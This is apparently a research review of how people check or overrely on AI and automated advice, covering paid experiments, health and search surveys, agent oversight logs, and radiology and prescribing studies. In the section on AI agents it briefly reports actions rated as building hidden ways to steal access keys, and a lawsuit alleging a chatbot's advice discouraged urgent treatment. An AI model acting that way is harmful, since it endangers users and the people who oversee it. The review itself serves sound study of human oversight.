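Both bonuses made people accept far fewer suggestions, including many they should have accepted. The reduction is large enough to be convincing, but the percentages in the first row probably exaggerate it because the analysis gives extra weight to people who almost always made the same choice. The simple average acceptance rates across the three kinds of photograph are about 48%, 21% and 33%.

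There is much less evidence that the bonuses improved decisions. Holstein and colleagues report a statistically significant increase in accuracy from the targeted bonus, but of only 1 percentage point. With 60 people in each group, an effect of that size (d = 0.09) would normally give a p-value of about 0.6, but the paper reports a p-value below 0.001. The weighting may have made the results seem more precise than they were. Accuracy rose more on photographs where people usually do better than the AI, from 49.9% to 57.3%, but even that effect (d = 0.25) would not normally be significant in groups of this size.

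Some participants got around the rules by looking at the AI's suggestion, choosing to classify the photograph themselves, and then entering the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Participants chose to work alone but gave the same answer as the AI on 45% of photographs with the fixed bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with standard pay. Those on standard pay had nothing to gain from pretending, so 17% is a rough estimate of how often people really agreed with the AI.

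An employer who pays for independent work can therefore get work that only looks independent. The targeted bonus reduced this problem by paying for independent work only where the AI was likely to be wrong, but this approach depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. The bonus also made the task more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer photographs.

### Bonuses for work that people could check

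On the cost-benefit view, a bonus should reduce overreliance most where people can find an AI's errors with a little effort, as it did in the maze experiment. But in two experiments with more realistic tasks, bonuses had little or no effect.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people each review ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers varied whether people could earn a bonus for good performance, whether they had to supply the correct figure when they flagged an error, and whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong.

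The bonus had no consistent effect on accuracy, on how many errors people missed or on how many correct figures they changed, although the researchers had predicted that it would discourage mental shortcuts and make people more accurate. The finding that people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure gives more support to the cost-benefit view.

People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked automation. This is a correlation, and sceptical people may differ in other ways. But the researchers measured attitudes a week before the task, so reviewing the AI's figures can't have caused those attitudes.

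In a task even closer to everyday checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The workers could search the web, and some also had help from a second AI that had looked for evidence. That AI judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, but only 60.5% of those it was least sure about.

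A bonus made almost no difference to workers' accuracy. Workers without the AI's help were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus and 68.9% with one. Workers who saw the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, were right 73.3% of the time without a bonus and 72.4% with one. The bonus didn't appear to reduce overreliance either. What the AI showed workers mattered more than the bonus. They relied on it too much when they saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only the evidence.

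A bonus helped in the mazes but not here, possibly because the workers were already trying about as hard as they were going to. People on crowdwork sites need good ratings to keep getting work, so a careless answer may cost them more than the bonus is worth. Another possibility is that judging evidence takes a skill that tracing a line through a maze doesn't. A worker who finds two web pages that disagree may not know which to believe, even with a bonus for getting it right.

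Earlier research on online work found a similar pattern. Holstein and colleagues cite a study by Ho and colleagues in which performance pay improved quality only on tasks where extra effort made a difference. Beck and colleagues cite two other experiments in which performance pay had no effect on people's work.

### The paid experiments compared

The table covers the experiments in which researchers varied how much people could earn or lose while they had an AI, an algorithm or a formula to rely on. Where they measured only how much people relied on advice in general, the table gives that instead of overreliance. A dash means there is no clear basis for an entry.

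| Experiment | Pay compared | AI wrong | Could people check? | Feedback | Time | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, Study 4 | $0.01 or $0.50 per maze | About 25% | Yes, by tracing the route | In practice only | – | Fell | – |
| Johnson | Up to £1.50 or £4.50 for 40 images, with different stories | 30% | Yes, by recounting symptoms | In practice only | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
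| Greiner and colleagues | Fixed pay, pay for accuracy or a tournament | Estimates, not right or wrong | Only against own estimate | – | Rose, mostly before advice | Reliance rose | – |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | Nothing, or $0.20 and a lottery entry | About 50% | Yes, by working it out | After every question, with the bonus | – | Fell | Fell |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Studies 2 to 4 | Nothing, or $0.10 gained or lost | Almost 100% | Mainly from memory | None | – | Fell | – |
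| Haduong and Smith, first version | Fixed pay, or $0.10 or $0.80 lost per error | 50% | No | None | No clear change | Rose at $0.10, unchanged at $0.80 | Fell at $0.80 |
| Haduong and Smith, revision | $0.50 gained, with or without $0.80 lost per error | 50% | No | None | – | Rose | No clear change |
| Holstein and colleagues | Same maximum, with or without a bonus for independent work | About 50% | Yes, by looking at the photograph | – | Rose with targeted bonus | Fell | Rose |
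| Beck and colleagues | With or without a bonus | Varied | Yes, against the company's table | – | – | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| Jain and colleagues | With or without a bonus | 12% overall, 40% on the hardest sentences | Yes, on the web | – | – | No clear change | – |
| Bizer and colleagues | €3 to lose or €3 to gain | 30% | No | – | – | Reliance fell with a possible loss | – |
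| Arkes and colleagues | Nothing, or $0.10 per right prediction | 30% | No | – | – | Reliance fell | – |
| Ashton | With or without a prize | – | No | – | – | Reliance fell | – |

Across these experiments, the amount of money at stake doesn't predict how deference changes. A $0.10 incentive reduced deference to wrong advice about films, while an $0.80 penalty increased it for hotel reviews. A bonus clearly affected deference on mazes but had no effect on emissions figures. The experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing them by amount is little help in predicting what would happen if one of them had paid more.

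How well people could do the task themselves explains more of the results. Overreliance fell in mazes, trick questions and blurred photographs, where many people could find the right answer if they tried. It rose in Johnson's bone-disease task and the revised hotel-review experiment, where they often couldn't. The film questions fit less well because most people didn't know the answers, though almost any reason to ignore the AI would have reduced overreliance there. The emissions and fact-checking experiments don't fit, because people could check the answers but the bonus didn't help.

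The table also shows that these experiments reveal little about checking. Few even have a usable measure of time. Only two showed a clear change in both overreliance and underreliance, and both fell in only one of those, Shaw and Nave's experiment, in which people also received feedback.

### Is there a dose-response curve?

None of these experiments used enough levels of pay to draw a dose-response curve, which would show how deference changes as the amount at stake rises. Most compared a single bonus with no bonus. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two amounts, which can show a difference but not whether the effect grows steadily, levels off or reverses at higher amounts. Greiner and colleagues used three kinds of payment, which differed in more than size.

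The first version of Haduong and Smith's experiment came closest to testing the effect of size, with fixed pay and two sizes of penalty. RSR fell with the small penalty and returned to its starting level with the large one. That could mean that small penalties make people worse at resisting bad advice and larger ones undo the harm. But the effects were tiny and the bonus ran out after three errors, so the pattern could also be noise. Holstein and colleagues mention another experiment, by Wang, Lu and Yin, that varied the reward for each correct decision. It was designed to predict whether people would accept advice and didn't examine overreliance.

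*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a registered plan for an experiment that varies the penalty more systematically. In it, 400 people would count objects in pictures, earning $0.25 for each right answer and losing $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375 for each wrong one. The AI would be right two-thirds of the time, so following it would make money on average at every penalty level. The registry entry, last updated in September 2026, contains no results.

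The design avoids several problems of the earlier experiments. Participants can check the AI by counting the objects themselves. The researchers record separately whether participants look at the AI's answer and whether they use a button to adopt it. The researchers also ask participants how accurate they think the AI is, which could help separate the effect of a larger penalty from the effect of believing that errors are common. They ask how much participants would pay to use the AI, and expect those facing larger penalties to offer more. If the researchers are right, higher stakes would make people value the AI's help more, even if people also examine its answers more carefully.

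Even good results would show how deference changes over only a small range of stakes. The difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer ranges from $0.375 to $0.625. If counting the objects takes 10 cents' worth of effort, the model predicts that at the smallest penalty people should follow an AI that is up to 27 percentage points less accurate than they are, and at the largest, up to 16 points less accurate. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an overall effect of having the AI. With about 133 people facing each penalty, they could reliably detect a difference between two penalties only if the AI's effect on accuracy differed by at least about 5 points.

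## What people do with important questions in everyday use

In everyday use, people bring their own questions to AI, and a wrong answer can do no harm, waste an afternoon or damage their health. Many people tell researchers that they check answers more carefully when more is at stake. Researchers can't yet confirm this from records of what people click, approve or interrupt, because those records rarely show how much each question mattered to the person asking.

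### What people say about AI at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during 59% of them. Critical thinking included setting goals and rewording prompts as well as checking facts.

Participants then explained their answers in their own words. A common reason for thinking critically, mentioned by 116 people, was to avoid a bad outcome. One used ChatGPT to help write a record of her training as a pharmacist, and double-checked it because she could be suspended if it was wrong. But 55 people said they hadn't thought critically about a task because it was trivial, such as writing a social media post or summarising meeting minutes.

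Microsoft Research, where most of the researchers worked, later said the survey suggested that when stakes are higher, people "naturally engage in more thorough evaluation". This goes further than the data, because Lee and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate how much was at stake in each task. They therefore couldn't test whether people thought more critically about the tasks that mattered more. The figures of 116 and 55 are the numbers of people who mentioned a reason, not how often people checked.

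For each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale, the odds that a participant reported thinking critically were about half as high. People may therefore check the AI's work less on an important task than on a trivial one if they are more confident that it can do the important task.

Pressure at work can also discourage checking. One sales representative used AI to meet a daily quota "or risk losing my job", and had little time to think about the results. The threat to this person's job came from working slowly rather than from a wrong answer. In all, 44 people blamed a lack of time.

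### What people say they do after a health answer

Several polls have asked Americans what they did after getting health advice from AI. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. Of those who had used AI for advice about their physical health in the past year, 58% said they followed up with a doctor or other provider. Of those who had used it for advice about their mental health, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional.

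West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a late-2025 Gallup survey of 5,660 adults. Among people who had used AI for health advice in the past 30 days, 84% still saw a healthcare provider, but 14% said they had skipped seeing one because of the AI's advice.

A visit to a doctor can reveal an error in an AI answer, but people may not go for that reason. In KFF's poll, 28% of people who used AI for health said a major reason for using it was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. Many of them would presumably have seen the provider anyway. In a later poll of 2,480 adults, KFF (2026) asked how often people followed up with a health professional specifically to verify information, but only about information from social media. Of those who used social media for health, 36% followed up to verify what they found at least most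 of the time.

People who don't follow up may care just as much about the answer. In KFF's first poll, 19% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a provider. Among uninsured adults, 30% used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults, which may partly explain why fewer people followed up on that advice.

Neither KFF nor West Health reports whether people with more worrying symptoms followed up more often, so their figures can't show the effect of stakes. The figures may also be a poor guide to legal and financial questions, because many people have a doctor but few have a lawyer or an accountant they can call.

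### How often people open the sources

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,653 US adults in April 2025 about the AI answers that appear above search results. Among respondents who look up health information online, 65% said they always or often went on to follow links to websites or other resources, while 8% said they rarely or never did.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data from 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app track them. When a search page included an AI summary, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on a result in 15% of visits.

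Google objected that Pew's method was flawed and its searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Pew's method does have limits. The researchers repeated each search in April to see whether it produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different summary or none. They also counted only the next page a person visited.

An experiment has since confirmed that Google's AI summaries reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people and tracked their browsing for up to two weeks. A browser extension hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results if they could see the summary and 0.61 if they couldn't.

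This drop doesn't mean that people checked less, because someone who sees no summary has no AI answer to check and usually has to open a page to get an answer at all. Only clicks made after seeing a summary could be checks. Agarwal and Sen's participants made many more of these than Pew's figures would suggest. That may be because Agarwal and Sen counted every click rather than only the next page, and recruited only people who browsed a lot on a desktop computer.

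### Why reported and recorded checking differ

People probably overstate how careful they are. Some participants in Kupfer and colleagues' job-applicant experiment seem to have done so, and the people in Annenberg's survey may have described what they think they should do rather than what they actually do.

But exaggeration may not explain the whole gap, because Annenberg asked about health and Pew's records cover every topic. Suppose one in ten visits to pages with a summary was about health, and people clicked on a link in half of those visits. Health visits with a click would then make up 5% of all visits. To reach Pew's total of about 9%, people would need to click in only about 4% of the other visits. So people could be checking answers to health questions often, even though Pew's average is low.

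Clicks also miss many kinds of checking. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 114 people described comparing an AI answer with outside sources such as manuals, official guidelines or a separate web search, while only 23 described checking the sources the AI cited. Someone who reads a paracetamol leaflet or phones a pharmacist leaves no trace in a browser or chatbot. The true rate of checking is therefore probably well above the 1% figure, though probably below 65%.

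### When different people ask different questions

Even accurate checking rates for each topic could wrongly suggest that higher stakes make people check more, because the people who ask serious questions may differ from those who ask trivial ones. Suppose careful people check 80% of AI answers and casual people check 20%, whatever the topic. If careful people ask most of the health questions and casual people ask most of the film questions, health answers will be checked more often even though the topic doesn't affect how often any individual checks.

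| | Health questions | Film questions |
|---|---|---|
| From careful people | 70, of which they check 56 | 30, of which they check 24 |
| From casual people | 30, of which they check 6 | 70, of which they check 14 |
| Total checked | 62 out of 100 | 38 out of 100 |

A survey would find far more checking of health answers, even though nobody in the example checks a health answer more readily than a film answer.

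People differ so much in how readily they click on search results that a modest difference in who asks about each topic could produce a large difference in clicks. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed Pew's records with a statistical model that separates each person's habits from the features of each search. The odds of clicking on a result were about half as high when the page had an AI summary. The odds were about five times as high for someone one standard deviation above the average in their tendency to click as for an average person.

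The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If people who can't afford a doctor ask AI more health questions, they will follow up less often, which could hide a real effect of stakes.

Comparing how the same person treats questions that person considers more and less important would avoid this problem. No study seems to have both asked users how important each of their questions was and recorded whether they checked the answers. Ibrahim and colleagues note a general lack of evidence about overreliance on chatbots in practice, partly because good ways to measure overreliance are lacking.

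The closest evidence comes from *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews*, published by the search marketing newsletter Growth Memo and sponsored by two search marketing firms. Seventy people each did eight assigned Google searches. The researchers recorded their screens and spoken thoughts, and measured how far they scrolled down the AI summary.

| Type of search | Average share of the summary scrolled |
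|---|---|
| Do-it-yourself or how-to | 54% |
| Health | 52% |
| Finance | 46% |
| Best time to buy | 41% |
| Discount codes | 34% |

Growth Memo concludes that people engage more deeply, and look harder for confirmation elsewhere, when they have more to lose, but its scrolling figures support this only weakly. People scrolled slightly further for practical tasks, such as waterproofing boots, than for health. There were only one or two searches of each type, so the length or layout of a particular summary could explain the differences. The figures also leave out anyone who looked at a summary for less than five seconds, so the group of people measured isn't exactly the same for every topic.

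The searches were also assigned, so a participant looking up the risks of artificial sweeteners had no more at stake than one looking for a discount code, unless they happened to care about the answer. Participants who scrolled may have read more of the summary, but that doesn't mean they checked it. The researchers found that people opened a second ordinary link for reassurance in 38% of sessions with a summary, but they don't break that figure down by type of search.

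### Approving and interrupting AI agents

AI agents are programs that take actions, such as editing files or sending messages. Users can check an agent's work by approving each action in advance or by watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its AI model, Claude. Claude rated the risk of each action from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the levels in between and didn't ask users how much was at stake.

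Most of the actions were low-risk, and about 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Anthropic doesn't report whether that share was higher for riskier actions, but it does report that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks aren't necessarily risky, and approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so all these percentages may be too high.

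Anthropic also gives average scores for groups of similar actions, covering both risk and how independently the agent seemed to be acting. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for independence, trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 and 7.7, and building hidden ways to steal access keys scored 6.0 and 8.0. These examples don't show that people consistently give agents more freedom when less is at stake, because the riskiest of the three also scored highest for independence. Anthropic believes that many such actions were tests. It also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades involved real money, which would greatly affect the stakes.

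Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, show why no single measure of checking is enough. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for the most experienced users. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), and next most often because it was slow or doing too much (17%). Anthropic doesn't report how often users interrupted because an action seemed risky.

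### When people misjudge what is at stake

People can respond only to the stakes they perceive. One user, an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week, told PBS that she doesn't necessarily have time "if it's something that I feel is minor". But a problem that feels minor may be serious. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died as a result.

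People often use AI to find out how serious a problem is. In KFF's first poll, 16% of all adults had used it in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that some people use chatbots to make their own diagnoses, and that nearly everyone who uses them for health finds the information helpful. But false reassurance may also seem helpful, at least at first.

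False reassurance is especially hard to catch because it lowers what the person thinks is at stake. Suppose seeing a doctor costs $200 in money and time, the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a doctor would catch 80% of its errors. By the cost-benefit rule, the visit is worthwhile if a wrong answer would cause a loss of more than $5,000. If the AI persuades someone that the worst possible outcome is a week of discomfort, they will stay home, however dangerous the illness is. If it instead wrongly warns that a harmless rash could be dangerous, the same person will see a doctor, who will probably correct the mistake. People who check more when they think more is at stake will therefore catch a larger share of an AI's false alarms than of its false reassurances.

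## Checking automated advice in medicine

Doctors and pharmacists can usually tell better than patients when a wrong answer would be dangerous, and they know where to check it. If people check more when more is at stake, clinicians should check most carefully when the danger to the patient is greatest. They should also be more careful with real patients than in studies, where a mistake harms no one. Researchers can test this second prediction without AI by having radiologists read the same images at work and in a study.

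### Mammograms at work and in a study

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms (breast X-rays) that they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. The researchers then compared the radiologists' decisions in the clinic and the experiment about which women to call back for more tests. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the experiment (p = 0.035), and their performance in the clinic also varied less between radiologists (p < 0.01).

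Gur's result would fit with real patients making radiologists more careful, but it could instead come from software. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis only during the clinical readings.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, got the opposite result. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists, none of whom reported recognising an added case. The radiologists missed 15 of the cancers (30%). Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

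Radiologists missed more than twice as many cancers in the clinic, where they believed that a woman's health depended on the reading, as they did in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues think this is because cancer appeared in only about 1% of mammograms in the clinic, compared with 50% in the laboratory. People who seldom find what they are looking for tend to stop searching sooner and hesitate to report doubtful signs. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time, and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time. That task differed from reading mammograms, but it shows that rarity alone can produce a gap as large as the one Evans and colleagues found.

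The result does not fit well with the view that people weigh effort against losses. On that view, when the chance of cancer falls from 50% to 1%, a careful look is worth one-fiftieth as much, unless the loss from a miss rises to compensate. Missing a real patient's cancer is surely more than 50 times worse than missing one in a study, so a radiologist who felt even a modest part of that loss should have looked more carefully in the clinic. Evans and colleagues suggest instead that the response to rare targets is deeply ingrained, which would make it hard to adjust when the stakes are high.

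However, the comparison can't show that stakes made no difference. With cancer at 1% and no patient at risk, the radiologists might have missed more than 30%. To test this, they would have to read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory. If the share of cancers were raised in the clinic instead, they would soon notice the experiment.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Soh and colleagues tried to keep the conditions more alike. Ten experienced readers in Australia each reread 200 mammograms they had already reported on in the clinic. Five did so twice, once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory, with the women's earlier mammograms available both times. The other five read in the laboratory without the earlier mammograms.

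The readers' ratings agreed with their original ones about equally well at the workplace (0.72) and in the laboratory (0.73), and slightly less well without the earlier images (0.69). The agreement is weaker than these figures suggest, because unrelated ratings would score about 0.5 on this measure. But when five other readers rated the same images twice in identical conditions, their agreement was only 0.77. Much of the difference between the clinical and test ratings therefore seems to be ordinary inconsistency.

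Readers also scored somewhat higher in the tests than in the clinic, perhaps because they caught more cancers. This may be due more to how Soh and colleagues chose the images than to how carefully the readers looked. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, which fixed the clinical detection rate at about 50%. A reader who would normally catch 70% of such cancers should do better on the test without trying any harder. The five other readers did catch 70% of the cancers in a set built this way.

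The physical setting seems to matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* (2022) compared 325 readings of test mammograms at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own clinics and found no overall difference in performance. No patient's care depended on the readings in either setting.

A test may not identify who is careful at work, even if groups perform similarly in both settings. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared 83 US radiologists' test results with their clinical records. The correlation was 0.15 for the share of cancers they caught and 0.14 for the share of healthy women they didn't call back, and neither was clearly above zero. The correlation for cancers rose to 0.46 when the tests contained fewer cancers and those cancers were harder to see, which is closer to clinical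 work.

Their data also show that radiologists caught cancers about as often in the tests as in the clinic when the images were the same. Judged by who really had cancer, radiologists caught 72% to 83% in the different tests, and 73% to 83% when those images first came through the clinic. The overall averages could suggest that the radiologists tried much harder with real patients, since they caught 87% of cancers in the clinic but scored only 69% on the equivalent measure in the tests. These averages aren't comparable, because the tests used unusually difficult images and the 69% score measured agreement with experts about whom to call back.

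| Comparison | Result | What differed besides the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Gur and colleagues | Better and less variable in the clinic | Software help only in the clinic, more cancers in the study |
| Evans and colleagues | Fewer cancers missed in the study | Cancer in 50% of study images and about 1% of clinic images |
| Soh and colleagues | Moderate agreement, somewhat higher scores in the tests | Images chosen partly for the reader's past mistakes, more cancers in the tests |
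| Miglioretti and colleagues | Similar share of cancers caught, fewer false alarms in some tests | Mostly different radiologists, digitised films on ordinary computers, more cancers in the tests |

Withholding earlier mammograms can also make a study less like clinical practice. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* (2025), previous research mostly found that earlier images reduce false alarms without changing how many cancers radiologists catch. Without them, radiologists could therefore call back more healthy women even if they were just as careful.

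In all four comparisons, the radiologists or their employers knew when a reading was a test, and the share of cancers also changed, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of having a patient at risk.

### Paying radiologists for accuracy

Researchers can vary the stakes for radiologists by changing what they earn, since they can't randomly put patients at risk. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. They counted an answer as right if it matched the combined opinion of five specialists. By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average.

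In two parts of the experiment, which included 194 of the radiologists, the researchers randomly offered some of them a chance to win $120 for accuracy. The bonus had no clear effect on accuracy, time or clicks. When radiologists had only the X-ray, the probabilities they gave were off by an average of 0.22 with or without the bonus, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 10%. The effect on effort is less certain. Radiologists spent an average of 156 seconds on each patient without the bonus, and the bonus could have reduced this by as much as 27 seconds or increased it by as much as 20.

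The chance to win $120 gave radiologists little reason to slow down. The researchers set the odds so that about 30% of participants in a pilot would have won. If extra care doubled someone's chance to 60%, it would be worth $36, or 60 cents for each of the 60 patients that most participants saw. Agarwal and colleagues use a radiologist's wage of $3.60 a minute, so 60 cents pays for ten seconds of work. The cost-benefit view would therefore also predict very little change, so the result isn't evidence against it.

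The bonus may have made radiologists trust the AI more when they had no clinical history. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction moved their estimates 0.033 closer to it without the bonus and 0.054 closer with it. The difference would be significant if tested alone, but a joint test of all the bonus's effects on agreement with the AI was not significant (p = 0.17). The difference is in the same direction as in the Airbnb experiment, where people paid for accuracy relied more on an algorithm.

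Agarwal and colleagues trace the radiologists' mistakes to how they combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. In simplified form, their model is

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

A radiologist who correctly combined their own reading with the AI's prediction would give each a weight of 1, counting only what the prediction added to their own reading. In one set of estimates, radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26, which was far too low, and their own reading a weight of 0.88. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray.

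For example, a radiologist might notice a faint shadow and judge it harmless. The AI then gives a 40% chance of disease based on the same shadow. If disease is usually much rarer than that, the radiologist takes the prediction as a new reason for concern and raises their estimate, in effect counting the shadow twice. This could explain why the AI's help made radiologists less accurate when its predictions were uncertain, even though they gave its predictions too little weight overall. Trying harder wouldn't necessarily fix the mistake, because they would need to know how far the AI's reading overlapped with theirs. In this respect, the experiment supports the view that effort alone often doesn't catch errors.

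The study also compared its participants with the radiologists who had originally reported on these X-rays, when real patients depended on the result. Both groups disagreed with the specialists' combined opinion on about 19% of the main findings. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign of similar skill and effort. But the groups were made up of different people, and a less careful group could have done equally well if it was more skilled.

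### When prescribing software stays silent

Experiments on prescribing measure checking more directly, because the software can record whether someone opened a reference. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera returned to their experiment with medical students and analysed when the students had looked up a drug. The software was sometimes off, sometimes correctly warned of the one dangerous drug on a patient's list, and sometimes missed that drug while raising a false alarm about a safe one.

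| Situation | Opened the drug's page | Made the error after opening it | Made the error without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug, software off | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous drug, correct alert | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Dangerous drug, software silent | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe drug, false alarm | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

The matching error rates in the last two rows are a coincidence. Students looked up the drug only a third as often when the software was on but silent as when it was off, though the danger from the drug was the same in both cases. They seem to have taken the silence as a sign that the drug was safe.

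Students missed 47.1% of the dangerous drugs with the software off and 77.1% when it was on but gave no warning, a rise of 30 percentage points. Less frequent checking accounts for only roughly 7 to 12 of those points. If students had opened the page just 15.4% of the time but otherwise made errors at the same rates as with the software off, they would have missed about 54%. If they had opened it as often when the software gave no warning as they did with it off, they would have missed about 65% instead of 77.1%.

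The rest probably came from students thinking less about what they already knew or had just read. Even among those who didn't open the page, far more missed the error when the software was on but gave no warning than when it was off. This split is rough, since students who look things up may differ from those who don't.

The experiment provides limited evidence about how stakes affect checking. A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant, but Lyell and colleagues don't compare how often students checked at each level. Because only one error was potentially lethal, a difference in checking between that error and the others could also have come from how familiar the drug was. The students' reward, two cinema vouchers, didn't depend on how well they prescribed.

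The students also had reason to underestimate the chance of an error. The researchers told them the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check. In fact, the software was wrong for half the patients for whom it was switched on. On the cost-benefit view, students who believed the description would have checked too little even if they cared a great deal about the patient.

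The absence of an alert also takes more work to check than an alert does. An alert names one drug, so checking it takes one look-up, but confirming that a list of eight drugs needs no alert can take eight. When Lyell and colleagues gave students eight drugs to prescribe instead of three, the share of time the students spent reading the reference fell from about 34% to 20%. However, the students opened the page for the dangerous drug about as often, and the longer list didn't clearly increase their errors.

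AI could reduce the number of alerts that staff see. *When Silence Signals Safety*, a 2026 editorial, describes systems that screen prescriptions, choose which ones a pharmacist should review first, and sometimes hide alerts that seem low-risk. Staff may then take the absence of an alert as confirmation that a prescription is correct. A wrongly hidden alert, like a chatbot's false reassurance, makes the stakes seem lower than they are.

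Experienced radiologists may have a similar weakness. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, reports on an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser about a study of AI in mammography. The radiologists used good judgment when the AI raised a false alarm, but tended to go along with it when it missed a cancer. In screening, a missed cancer is usually the more dangerous mistake. If clinicians checked in proportion to the danger, they should catch the AI's misses at least as well as its false alarms, but when the AI misses a cancer, it doesn't show them where to look as it does with a false alarm.

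### Do severe warnings get more attention?

Hospital prescribing software often ranks warnings about drug interactions by severity, and doctors frequently override them. A lower override rate for severe warnings would not by itself show that doctors check more carefully when the patient is in greater danger. Severe warnings may be right more often, so doctors could override fewer of them even if they gave every warning the same attention.

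Suppose a doctor spends the same few seconds on every warning, and accepts 80% of the warnings that are justified for the patient and 5% of those that aren't. Suppose also that 2% of minor warnings and 40% of severe ones are justified.

| | Minor warnings | Severe warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |
| Justified | 20 | 40 |
| Justified and accepted | 16 | 32 |
| Unjustified but accepted | 49 | 3 |
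| Overridden | 93.5% | 65% |

The doctor overrides 93.5% of minor warnings but only 65% of severe ones, without looking any harder at the severe ones.

The number of warnings also affects how people respond to them. Someone who sees ten minor warnings for each severe one may stop reading the minor ones and, if both kinds look alike, may dismiss a severe one out of habit. Some hospitals have switched off warnings below the severe level. If doctors there then accept a larger share of the remaining warnings, this could be because those warnings are more serious, more often right or less frequent. If the software also makes severe warnings harder to dismiss, doctors may accept them to avoid the extra work. People in *Bias in the Loop* flagged fewer errors when flagging took more work.

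A severity label also describes a drug interaction in general, not the danger to a particular patient. Someone may have taken both drugs together for years under close monitoring, so overriding a "severe" warning can be a careful decision. People can also accept a warning without checking it. In the prescribing experiment, students withheld the safe drug after 65% of false alarms, and in about two-thirds of those cases they hadn't opened the drug's page.

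Override rates by severity therefore can't show whether doctors check in proportion to the danger. A better study would compare severe and minor warnings that were equally frequent, accurate and easy to dismiss. It would also record whether doctors opened the patient's notes or a drug reference before deciding. Prescribing software could log this, as Lyell's did.

### AI in live screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms than the pairs did. These good results don't show whether the radiologists checked the AI's advice.

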